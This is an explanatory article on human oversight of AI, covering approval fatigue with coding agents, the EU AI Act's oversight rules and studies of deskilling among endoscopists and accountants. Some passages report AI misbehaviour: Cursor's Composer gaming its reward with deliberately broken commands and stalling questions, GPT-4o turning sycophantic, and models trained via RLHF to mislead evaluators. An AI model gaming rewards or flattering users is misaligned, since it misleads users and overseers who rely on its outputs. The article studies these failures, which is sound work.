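# Loss of human skill, human oversight of AI, and workers' satisfaction when AI assigns or takes over tasks

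## What does human oversight of AI require of the person doing it?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system's work and can correct, stop or override it. Governments and companies rely on it to catch errors that testing missed. They usually put a "human in the loop", a person who reviews, approves or takes part in the system's decisions while it operates. Pilots and power-station operators have supervised automatic systems for decades. AI has brought the same kind of job to doctors, recruiters and programmers, many of whom now check work they used to do themselves. Researchers disagree about how well people can oversee AI, and about whether they can keep doing it once AI has taken over the tasks that built their skills.

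Programmers are probably furthest along in delegation to AI, in which a person or employer gives a task to an AI system. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself, to fix a fault in a payments program. Before the agent runs a command that could change something on the engineer's machine, it asks for permission, and the engineer clicks "approve". When the agent finishes, its changes go into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they join the main code.

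Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and treats the figure as a sign that many of them click by reflex. Anthropic was defending a new default with fewer interruptions, and a careful engineer who saw mostly harmless commands would also approve nearly all of them, so the rate alone doesn't show whether users review the prompts carefully. The volume of prompts is more telling, because users face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and, according to Anthropic, spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

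Both kinds of engineer are in the loop, but only the careful kind has a substantive role, which means doing part of the work or forming an independent judgment instead of just approving outputs.

### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Approving each action gives the overseer the most control, since the AI agent can't act without consent. It also requires the overseer to make a new judgment about each action the agent proposes, at the pace the agent sets.

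When a person monitors a running system instead of approving each action, the agent proceeds unless they step in. They therefore have to stay attentive through long stretches when nothing goes wrong, recognise trouble without a prompt, and act before the damage is done. Users seem to move towards monitoring as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises steadily with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Some of these users have switched from approving actions to monitoring,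 but others may have stopped looking, and usage data of this kind would not easily separate the two groups.

Auditing afterwards removes the time pressure, but the auditor has to reconstruct what the system did, and why, from records and finished work, and can usually prevent only later harms. Code review is between approval and audit, because the agent has finished but the code has not yet taken effect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often code was reviewed in the public AI research code of 224 organisations. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests carried traceable signs of AI use, and the true share may be higher. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, and the rate for those with them was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when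 the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may be causing it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the "fleet operators", the review rate fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

A recorded review is also weak evidence of who did the thinking. In the developer survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Reviewers' understanding of one AI's work now often comes from another AI, although 89% check whether the comments an AI posts on a pull request are valid.

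### Four conditions, and how each one fails

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that a person is an effective overseer, meaning one who can reliably reduce risk, if and only if that person meets four conditions.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem. The overseer lacks causal power when the stop button doesn't work, or when the organisation routinely ignores their objections. Even an engineer who reviews the agent's code well lacks it if the team merges the code regardless of the review.

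Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would bring about. The knowledge need not be complete. But if the agent has written the fix in a programming language the engineer cannot read, oversight still fails, even if the engineer can veto the fix, is well rested and has good intentions.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it, which includes keeping one's attention on the job. Their example is a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Overload can have a similar effect. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth distinguishes "vigilance atrophy", which comes from too little stimulus, from "verification burdens", which come from too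 much. He cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. The two problems call for opposite remedies, and Hallsworth points out that one person can suffer from both on the same day.

The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns the high rankings of applicants of colour. This person has the power, knowledge and self-control that oversight requires, but uses them to do harm. Less extreme failures are surely more common. A recruiter responsible for preventing unfairness may also be responsible for inviting only the strongest candidates, and the two goals can conflict. An overseer who must file a report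 after every override may let a doubtful output pass.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions because they treat it as something that makes the conditions easier to meet. In their scheme, a loss of skill therefore counts as lost knowledge or lost power rather than as a separate kind of failure. For example, a doctor may no longer recognise a wrong diagnosis, or an operator may no longer be able to take over by hand.

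Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility also requires power, knowledge and self-control together, so an employer who withholds any of them cannot make the overseer morally responsible by writing it into the job description. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support for the link. In a drone-oversight task, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and a crash. This does not show that they actually knew less, but it suggests that conditions which can fail separately may tend to fail together in practice, since people who lose their choice may also lose their sense of understanding the situation.

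The scheme is a conceptual analysis, and its boundaries are imprecise. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the context, which Sterz and colleagues consider a strength. They also say that "learned carelessness", becoming less careful after a long run without errors, could count as a failure of either self-control or intentions.

### From conditions to a working arrangement

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on these conditions in a framework from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that people must be assigned and trained to do, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Judging this requires evidence about outcomes, whereas Sterz and colleagues' test can be applied to a job before the system goes live.

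Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient provides real-time oversight. A system designer who watches for declining accuracy across many cases, and eventually retrains the model, provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer who can order that retraining based on patient reports is the third layer. No single person has to catch every problem, as long as people in different layers communicate.

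The framework also breaks the overseer's task into smaller parts. Monitoring has three preconditions: the relevant information is available, the overseer notices it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the person be capable of acting, which covers authority, skill and willingness, and that the action be feasible within the time and cost the situation allows. This breakdown doesn't list self-control and motives separately; it puts lapses of attention and motivation under noticing, and willingness under capability. But it helps an investigator distinguish between reasons the overseer didn't know about a problem. The engineer may never have had the log file, may have scrolled past the relevant line, or may have read it and misunderstood it.

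How much skill oversight takes depends on what the employer expects. Gaube and colleagues list three ways for oversight to work, each more demanding than the last. In handover, the person takes over when the AI fails. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person overrides the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that the pair does better than either would alone. This ordering may understate the skill handover requires, because an engineer who has to finish the payments fix by hand needs to be able to write it.

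### What Article 14 asks

The best-known legal demand for oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers only the systems the Act classes as high-risk. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges the provider, the company that develops the system, to supply it in such a way that overseers can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

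- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

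For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Sterz and colleagues, who worked from a near-final version of the text, match points (a) and (c) to knowledge, (d) and (e) to power and self-control, and (b) to knowledge and self-control. Little in the list corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also note that the list covers the system's output but not its input, which an overseer may need to understand just as well.

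These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Legislators delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

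Hallsworth complains that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. On skills this is wrong. Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out, requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. But neither article requires deployers to maintain that competence, whether through practice without the AI, periodic tests or retraining at set intervals. A court could perhaps read "necessary competence" as a continuing requirement, so that an employer would be in breach if its overseers' skills had declined, but the text is not explicit. The 2026 amendment also softened the Act's general rule on AI literacy. Employers must now "support the development" of their staff's understanding of AI, but need not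 guarantee any particular level.

*The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, points out that a law guaranteeing that someone is able to intervene cannot ensure that this person can still tell when they should.

### Lost skill, missing skill and wandering attention

An overseer may miss an error for any of three reasons, which look alike from outside. The first is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The second is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. The third is inattention by someone whose skill is intact. An Anthropic employee whom Hallsworth quotes worries about the first two, fearing that skills will "atrophy or fail to develop" and that this will make it harder to use AI safely.

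Measuring unaided performance, which is how well someone does the task without AI, can distinguish inattention from lost skill and from skill that was never learned. An inattentive expert should do about as well as ever, while a deskilled one falls short of their own earlier results. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier results, so the fair comparison is with people who trained without AI. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Practice without AI may restore a lost skill, but it will do little for a radiologist who can still read scans well and has stopped looking at them closely.

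Besides catching errors, human skill provides a fallback when the AI fails or is unavailable. The unaided skill an employer can call on at those times is called fallback skill. Economists who model it as a reserve also use the term "engagement share" for the share of work that an employer routes through a person rather than leaving to the AI alone. It does not measure how psychologically engaged the person is. Most of this draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that automating a task removes the practice its human supervisor depends on.

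### Two meanings of "AI assignment"

"AI assignment" can mean delegation to AI, where a person assigns a task to an AI, as when the engineer hands the payments fault to a coding agent. It can also mean assignment by AI, where an AI assigns a task to a person, as when a delivery company's software decides which courier carries which parcel. The engineer can stop the agent, but the courier may have no say over the software. Where such a system counts as high-risk, Article 26 will require the employer to tell the affected workers about it in advance, but this notice does not give them control over it.

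AI can change how people feel about their work, whether it assigns tasks or takes them over. Task satisfaction is how content a person is with one task, while job satisfaction concerns the whole job. For example, a courier may dislike today's route but like the job. Self-efficacy is a person's belief in their own ability to do a task, which may not match their actual ability.

These feelings matter for oversight as well as wellbeing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies Sterz and colleagues' conditions to the design of the overseer's job. It argues that a stimulating task with some autonomy helps people stay attentive, and that satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely. Sterz and colleagues mention that when the job is badly designed, some overseers may stop trying to understand what the system is doing, and others may override its outputs to feel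 needed.

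## Why might handing work to AI weaken the people who oversee it?

Even an overseer with good intentions and a well-designed job may gradually lose the abilities the job requires. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Overseeing a system takes skill at the underlying task and awareness of what the system is doing at the moment.
2. People acquire and keep both by doing the task themselves.
3. Delegation to AI takes the task out of their hands.
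4. Delegation therefore makes them worse overseers, above all in the rare emergencies that demand the most of them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who thought human operators unreliable tried to remove them, but left them the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Operators also had to watch the automatic controls and take over when these failed.

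Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner's output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge holds that such skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of when to act and how strongly. A former expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may therefore control it like a beginner, unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

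Knowledge also fades, because people recall easily only what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of supervisors who had once run the process by hand. Those supervisors risk losing their skills (deskilling), and their successors, who would not have that experience, risk never acquiring them (never-skilling). An automated plant's early safety record is therefore a poor guide to its later one, because its first supervisors learned the job by hand. Programming may be in the same position now, since many of the engineers who review an AI agent's code learned to program without one.

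Operators lose awareness of the situation much faster than they lose skill, but they also regain awareness faster. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act within a minute has no time to do this, however skilled they are. Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge also says that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

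Frequent alarms would at least keep the operator in practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's paper is part review and part argument, and some parts are better supported than others. It cites studies on the difference between experts and beginners and on the limits of attention, but gives no measurement of how quickly skill decays. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument with case studies from three domains and found that the ironies had persisted even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

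### The same argument for AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge's operators only had to run the plant, but someone using an agent has to check it while doing their own work, often by answering one permission prompt after another. The result is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

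Anthropic later tested this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People don't lose a skill in an afternoon, so the drop points to fading attention. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so engineers protecting their own systems might do better.

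Agents also produce reasoning traces, plans, tool calls and exchanges between components faster than anyone can review them, according to Mitchell and colleagues. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched their agents work. They mostly reviewed the finished code, which they found hard to understand because they hadn't written it. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Whenever they asked the agent for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had altered something else.

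The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code looked fine.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and Passi is an author of both papers, so the interviews are not independent support for the position paper. The interviews also did not measure skill before and after developers used agents, and a developer who had forgotten nothing would still find unfamiliar code hard to read. They mainly document a loss of awareness, plus some cases, like the Go feature, in which the overseer never had the skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely on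 other research to support their claim about loss of skill, including a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

### When careless approvals become training data

Bainbridge's control systems did not learn from their operators, but AI agents can. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which poor oversight makes the next version of an agent harder to oversee:

1. A tired or distracted overseer approves actions without examining them.
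2. The developer treats the approvals as evidence that the agent did well.
3. Training on this evidence makes the agent better at winning approval, for instance by writing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.
4. Overseers examine such output even less, and their approvals become less informative still.

The authors call this a "potential" loop. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people approve things carelessly, and there is good evidence that developers train on how users respond. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into reward signals, the scores that training tries to raise. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training,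 and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These results could mean that the code improved or that users stopped checking it.

Composer did learn to exploit its reward. When it was likely to fail at a task, it deliberately issued broken commands, because Cursor discarded those examples and so never penalised them. It also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Both tricks exploited how Cursor calculated the reward and did not depend on inattentive users. Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get work done are hard to fool, so each attempt to cheat becomes something like a bug report. That is plausible for failures that users notice, but the loop involves failures that they miss.

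A case at OpenAI is closer to what Mitchell and colleagues have in mind. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward had probably contributed, along with other changes. Users who tried the update before launch liked it, but some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it four days into the rollout. The users were rating a chatbot's answers, though, and nothing indicates that fatigue affected their ratings.

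The best-known experiment on the subject is much weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to imitate human judgement. Human evaluators then approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were barely more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious bugs in the set-up, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. In the reading task, the training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the model that awarded the reward was not given the story. When they fixed these and other problems in one of the three settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not repeat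 the human study or retrain the programming model. They still accept that training on user feedback rewards misleading people, and say that this has happened in deployed products.

The last step, in which the retrained agent makes its overseers more careless, remains conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues give no example of an agent completing the whole loop, and the nearest evidence they cite is that people prefer and trust sycophantic chatbots. At both Cursor and OpenAI, staff noticed the problem and corrected it. The loop would continue only if users missed errors when approving work and developers missed them afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that developers are replacing some human feedback with AI feedback, and take this as a sign that human feedback is becoming a less reliable corrective. But this replacement would also weaken their loop, because careless human approvals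 would influence training less.

### Does checking need the skill of doing?

People often judge work that they could not produce themselves, so an overseer might lose the ability to do a task but still be able to check it. Bainbridge partly allows for this, noting that a monitor has to know how the process should behave but can get that knowledge from special training or displays. The developers in the interviews had also moved much of their oversight to before the agent wrote anything. They set limits on what it could do, agreed a plan with it and divided the task into parts small enough to test. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. Delegation also gives developers more practice at reviewing code, though less at writing it.

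But someone has to decide what to test, which requires anticipating how code goes wrong. In a pilot for the experiment by Wen and colleagues, student programmers who were checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests and tried no complicated inputs. The bugs in the training set-up do not affect this finding. Reading a lot of code may teach people to anticipate failures just as well as writing it does, but neither Bainbridge nor Mitchell and colleagues show whether this is true. The objection is much weaker when the overseer has to take over and do the task by hand.

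### Will people adapt?

Another objection is that the effects are modest and temporary. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents. If they do, systems designed around today's difficulties would be addressing a temporary problem.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference is a reason to expect slower adaptation, though adaptation could still happen. The difference also matters less for finished work such as a pull request, which a reviewer can read at their own pace.

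They also point to a growing number of people who report losing focus or ability, citing a blog post, an anonymous Reddit post and a Substack essay by a doctor who gave up AI note-taking. These accounts show that some people are struggling now, a point already conceded in the objection. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but brain connectivity during essay writing does not measure how well someone checks an agent.

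Their best reply is that if agents change faster than users can learn their weaknesses, what a user learned about one version may not hold for the next. They cite research in which training models to reason better made them invent or misuse tools more often. However, a newer agent may also make fewer mistakes overall, and the reply doesn't show which effect is larger.

The interviews suggest another problem with the objection, which is that people may adapt in ways that make their oversight worse. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the developers' shortcuts "necessary adaptations". They first disagreed about whether these were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, and settled the question by looking at why developers used them, but a good motive does not make a shortcut reliable. A developer who copes with the workload by assuming that the agent followed its plan will miss the cases where it did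 not. Other adaptations look more sensible. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them, so they may be saving their attention for more important decisions. To find out whether adaptation helps, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and count the errors they catch.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

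Losing a skill does not always matter. Bainbridge advises that a process should stop automatically where stopping it is simple and inexpensive, and then nobody needs the skill to rescue it. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, even a practised person cannot respond in time, so the response has to be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says, the process should not be built. Human skill matters when a process cannot simply be stopped but a person may have enough time to act, as with an aircraft in flight.

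By this standard, an engineer can forget the exact syntax of a programming language if tools catch every syntax error, but must still be able to recognise that a payments program will charge customers twice. Mitchell and colleagues don't answer this objection, though they answer others, including the claim that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. Their proposed remedies include regular work without AI, which would require an employer to know which skills to practise. Total harm could also fall despite weaker oversight if the AI fails much less often than the person it replaced, unless the remaining failures are much more severe.

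The limits of attention are fairly well established, and people need time to catch up with a process they haven't been following. The claims about skill need more evidence. Researchers would have to show that experienced people's unaided performance falls after months of delegating work to AI, that people who learn a job with AI don't develop the skill, and that either group then misses errors it would otherwise have caught. The feedback loop needs a separate test comparing how carefully people review an agent before and after its developer trains it on their approvals.

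## Do experienced workers lose skill when AI takes over their work?

Few researchers have measured how well experienced people work without AI both before and after they start using it. The best-known attempt, a study of Polish doctors, found that they performed clearly worse without AI within about three months. Later studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline, and researchers still dispute the cause of the Polish result. The clearest account of lost skill comes from an accounting department where ordinary software had done a task for more than ten years.

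### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking mainly for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors kept doing part of their work without it.

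All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the centres introduced the AI with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Missed adenomas don't appear in the records, so hospitals use this rate to judge how well a doctor searches. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas, and finding five adenomas in a patient counts the same as finding one.

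The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before.

The fall was uneven. Two centres that had started with high rates dropped by 8.4 and 12.1 points, while the published counts imply drops of about 1 and 4 points at the other two. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's change was small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may have played a part, since a centre whose rate is high partly through luck will tend to fall back. That could explain why those two centres fell furthest, but not why the overall rate fell.

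Some of the subgroup results also need care because the paper appears to misprint two signs in their confidence intervals. For the three surgeons, the printed interval excludes zero, but the counts imply one running from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 2.4. For the centre with the largest drop, the printed interval includes zero, but the counts support a real fall.

It is unclear whether the change harmed patients. The doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). They found six cancers before and eight after. Both findings are rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change in how often doctors made them.

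### Why the cause is uncertain

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same period, and much else changed at these centres. The later group of patients included more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), who tend to have more adenomas. The later group was also younger (median age 59, down from 62), and younger people tend to have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of patients had a colonoscopy, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

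The number of procedures also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that a busier schedule could have left the doctors tired or short of time. This is possible, but their total workload may have grown much less than the number of procedures in the study, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. The increase came mainly from Poland's suspension of its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records did not capture.

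On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. AI raises detection in trials, so the rate should have risen above the old level unless something was lowering detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that AI trials exaggerate the technology's benefits because the doctors in the comparison group have got worse. A change in the patients or in working conditions would produce the same pattern.

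Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is a poor explanation for it. These doctors still did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, and the analysed sample contains only about 39 AI-assisted procedures per doctor, compared with a career total of more than 2,000. Osmani doubts that a real skill could disappear so quickly and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. The researchers similarly suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite one experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support.

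These explanations describe inattention rather than deskilling in the strict sense. A doctor's detection rate in ordinary work depends on both how hard they look and how well they can recognise an adenoma, and the study did not test that ability separately.

The journal published three letters about the study in December 2025. In one of them, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors may have been reallocating their skills. With AI watching for polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more exposing the whole bowel surface or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data can't confirm that this shift happened, and a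 doctor who scans less would still find fewer adenomas without AI.

Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, pointed out that the study's detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, a type of growth that can also lead to cancer but looks quite different from ordinary adenomas. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori agreed that the loss might be larger for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this.

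The reply is also more cautious than some of the authors' earlier statements. In an interview published in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In the reply, they call the work "hypothesis-generating" and say that better studies are needed to determine whether the effect is genuine.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it doesn't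 require laboratory analysis.

The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after the clinics removed it. Three of the six did better in the last phase than in the first, and three did worse. The seven less experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either, but their results are hard to interpret because they were still learning the job.

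Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, with unaided performance dropping while people are using AI on other days and recovering once they stop. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work when the researchers measured them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. This could reasonably reconcile the two studies, but the Norwegian trial did not measure unaided work during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether the Norwegian doctors' unaided performance dropped during that phase.

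Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI, so they had little reason to get worse without it. AI did not improve their results while they were using it, and the researchers think some may have disliked the software or used it half-heartedly. The trial may also have missed a real loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and its measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, where much of AI's extra detection occurs.

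The Japanese study is a better test of the idea that performance drops while people are switching between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it from 2021 to 2023. The analysis covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in their unaided work, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

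This is the reverse of the Polish pattern, in which the centres with the highest rates lost the most. But doctors could have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and that improvement could hide a loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the study as reassuring, notes that the study covered a single hospital and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The editorial is wrong to say that the Polish fall was largest among less experienced endoscopists, because the Polish study included only experienced ones.

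A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in the Japanese data, doctors detected larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the group without AI. The cancer rate in that group was more than double the rate in the group with AI. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, the problem is how doctors work while the AI is on, and their unaided skill may be fine. However, the researchers matched the two groups of patients statistically rather than assigning them at random, so the group without AI may simply have included more people with cancer.

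Reviews describe this evidence differently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports only the Polish study as direct evidence on clinical deskilling and leaves out the other two. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies inconsistent, which is fairer.

There is even less evidence from other professions. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) discusses the Polish study alongside an Anthropic experiment with software engineers, but that experiment tested what people learned from a new task, not whether they had lost skills they already had.

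### Accountants without their software

Endoscopists still steer the camera and inspect the bowel when AI helps them. But *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes accountants who had handed over a task almost completely to their accounting software. When their firm switched to a less automated system, the staff found that they could no longer carry out one of their processes without the old software.

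An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), gives more detail on what appears to be the same case. The company was a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For more than ten years it had used a specialised program to track its fixed assets, which are long-term assets such as buildings and equipment. The program calculated how much value each asset lost over time and handled the related tax reporting. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system, and the accountants had to do these calculations themselves, usually in a spreadsheet. They had to relearn complicated procedures and thought they were likely to make mistakes. They could be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepared, even though they no longer fully understood the work.

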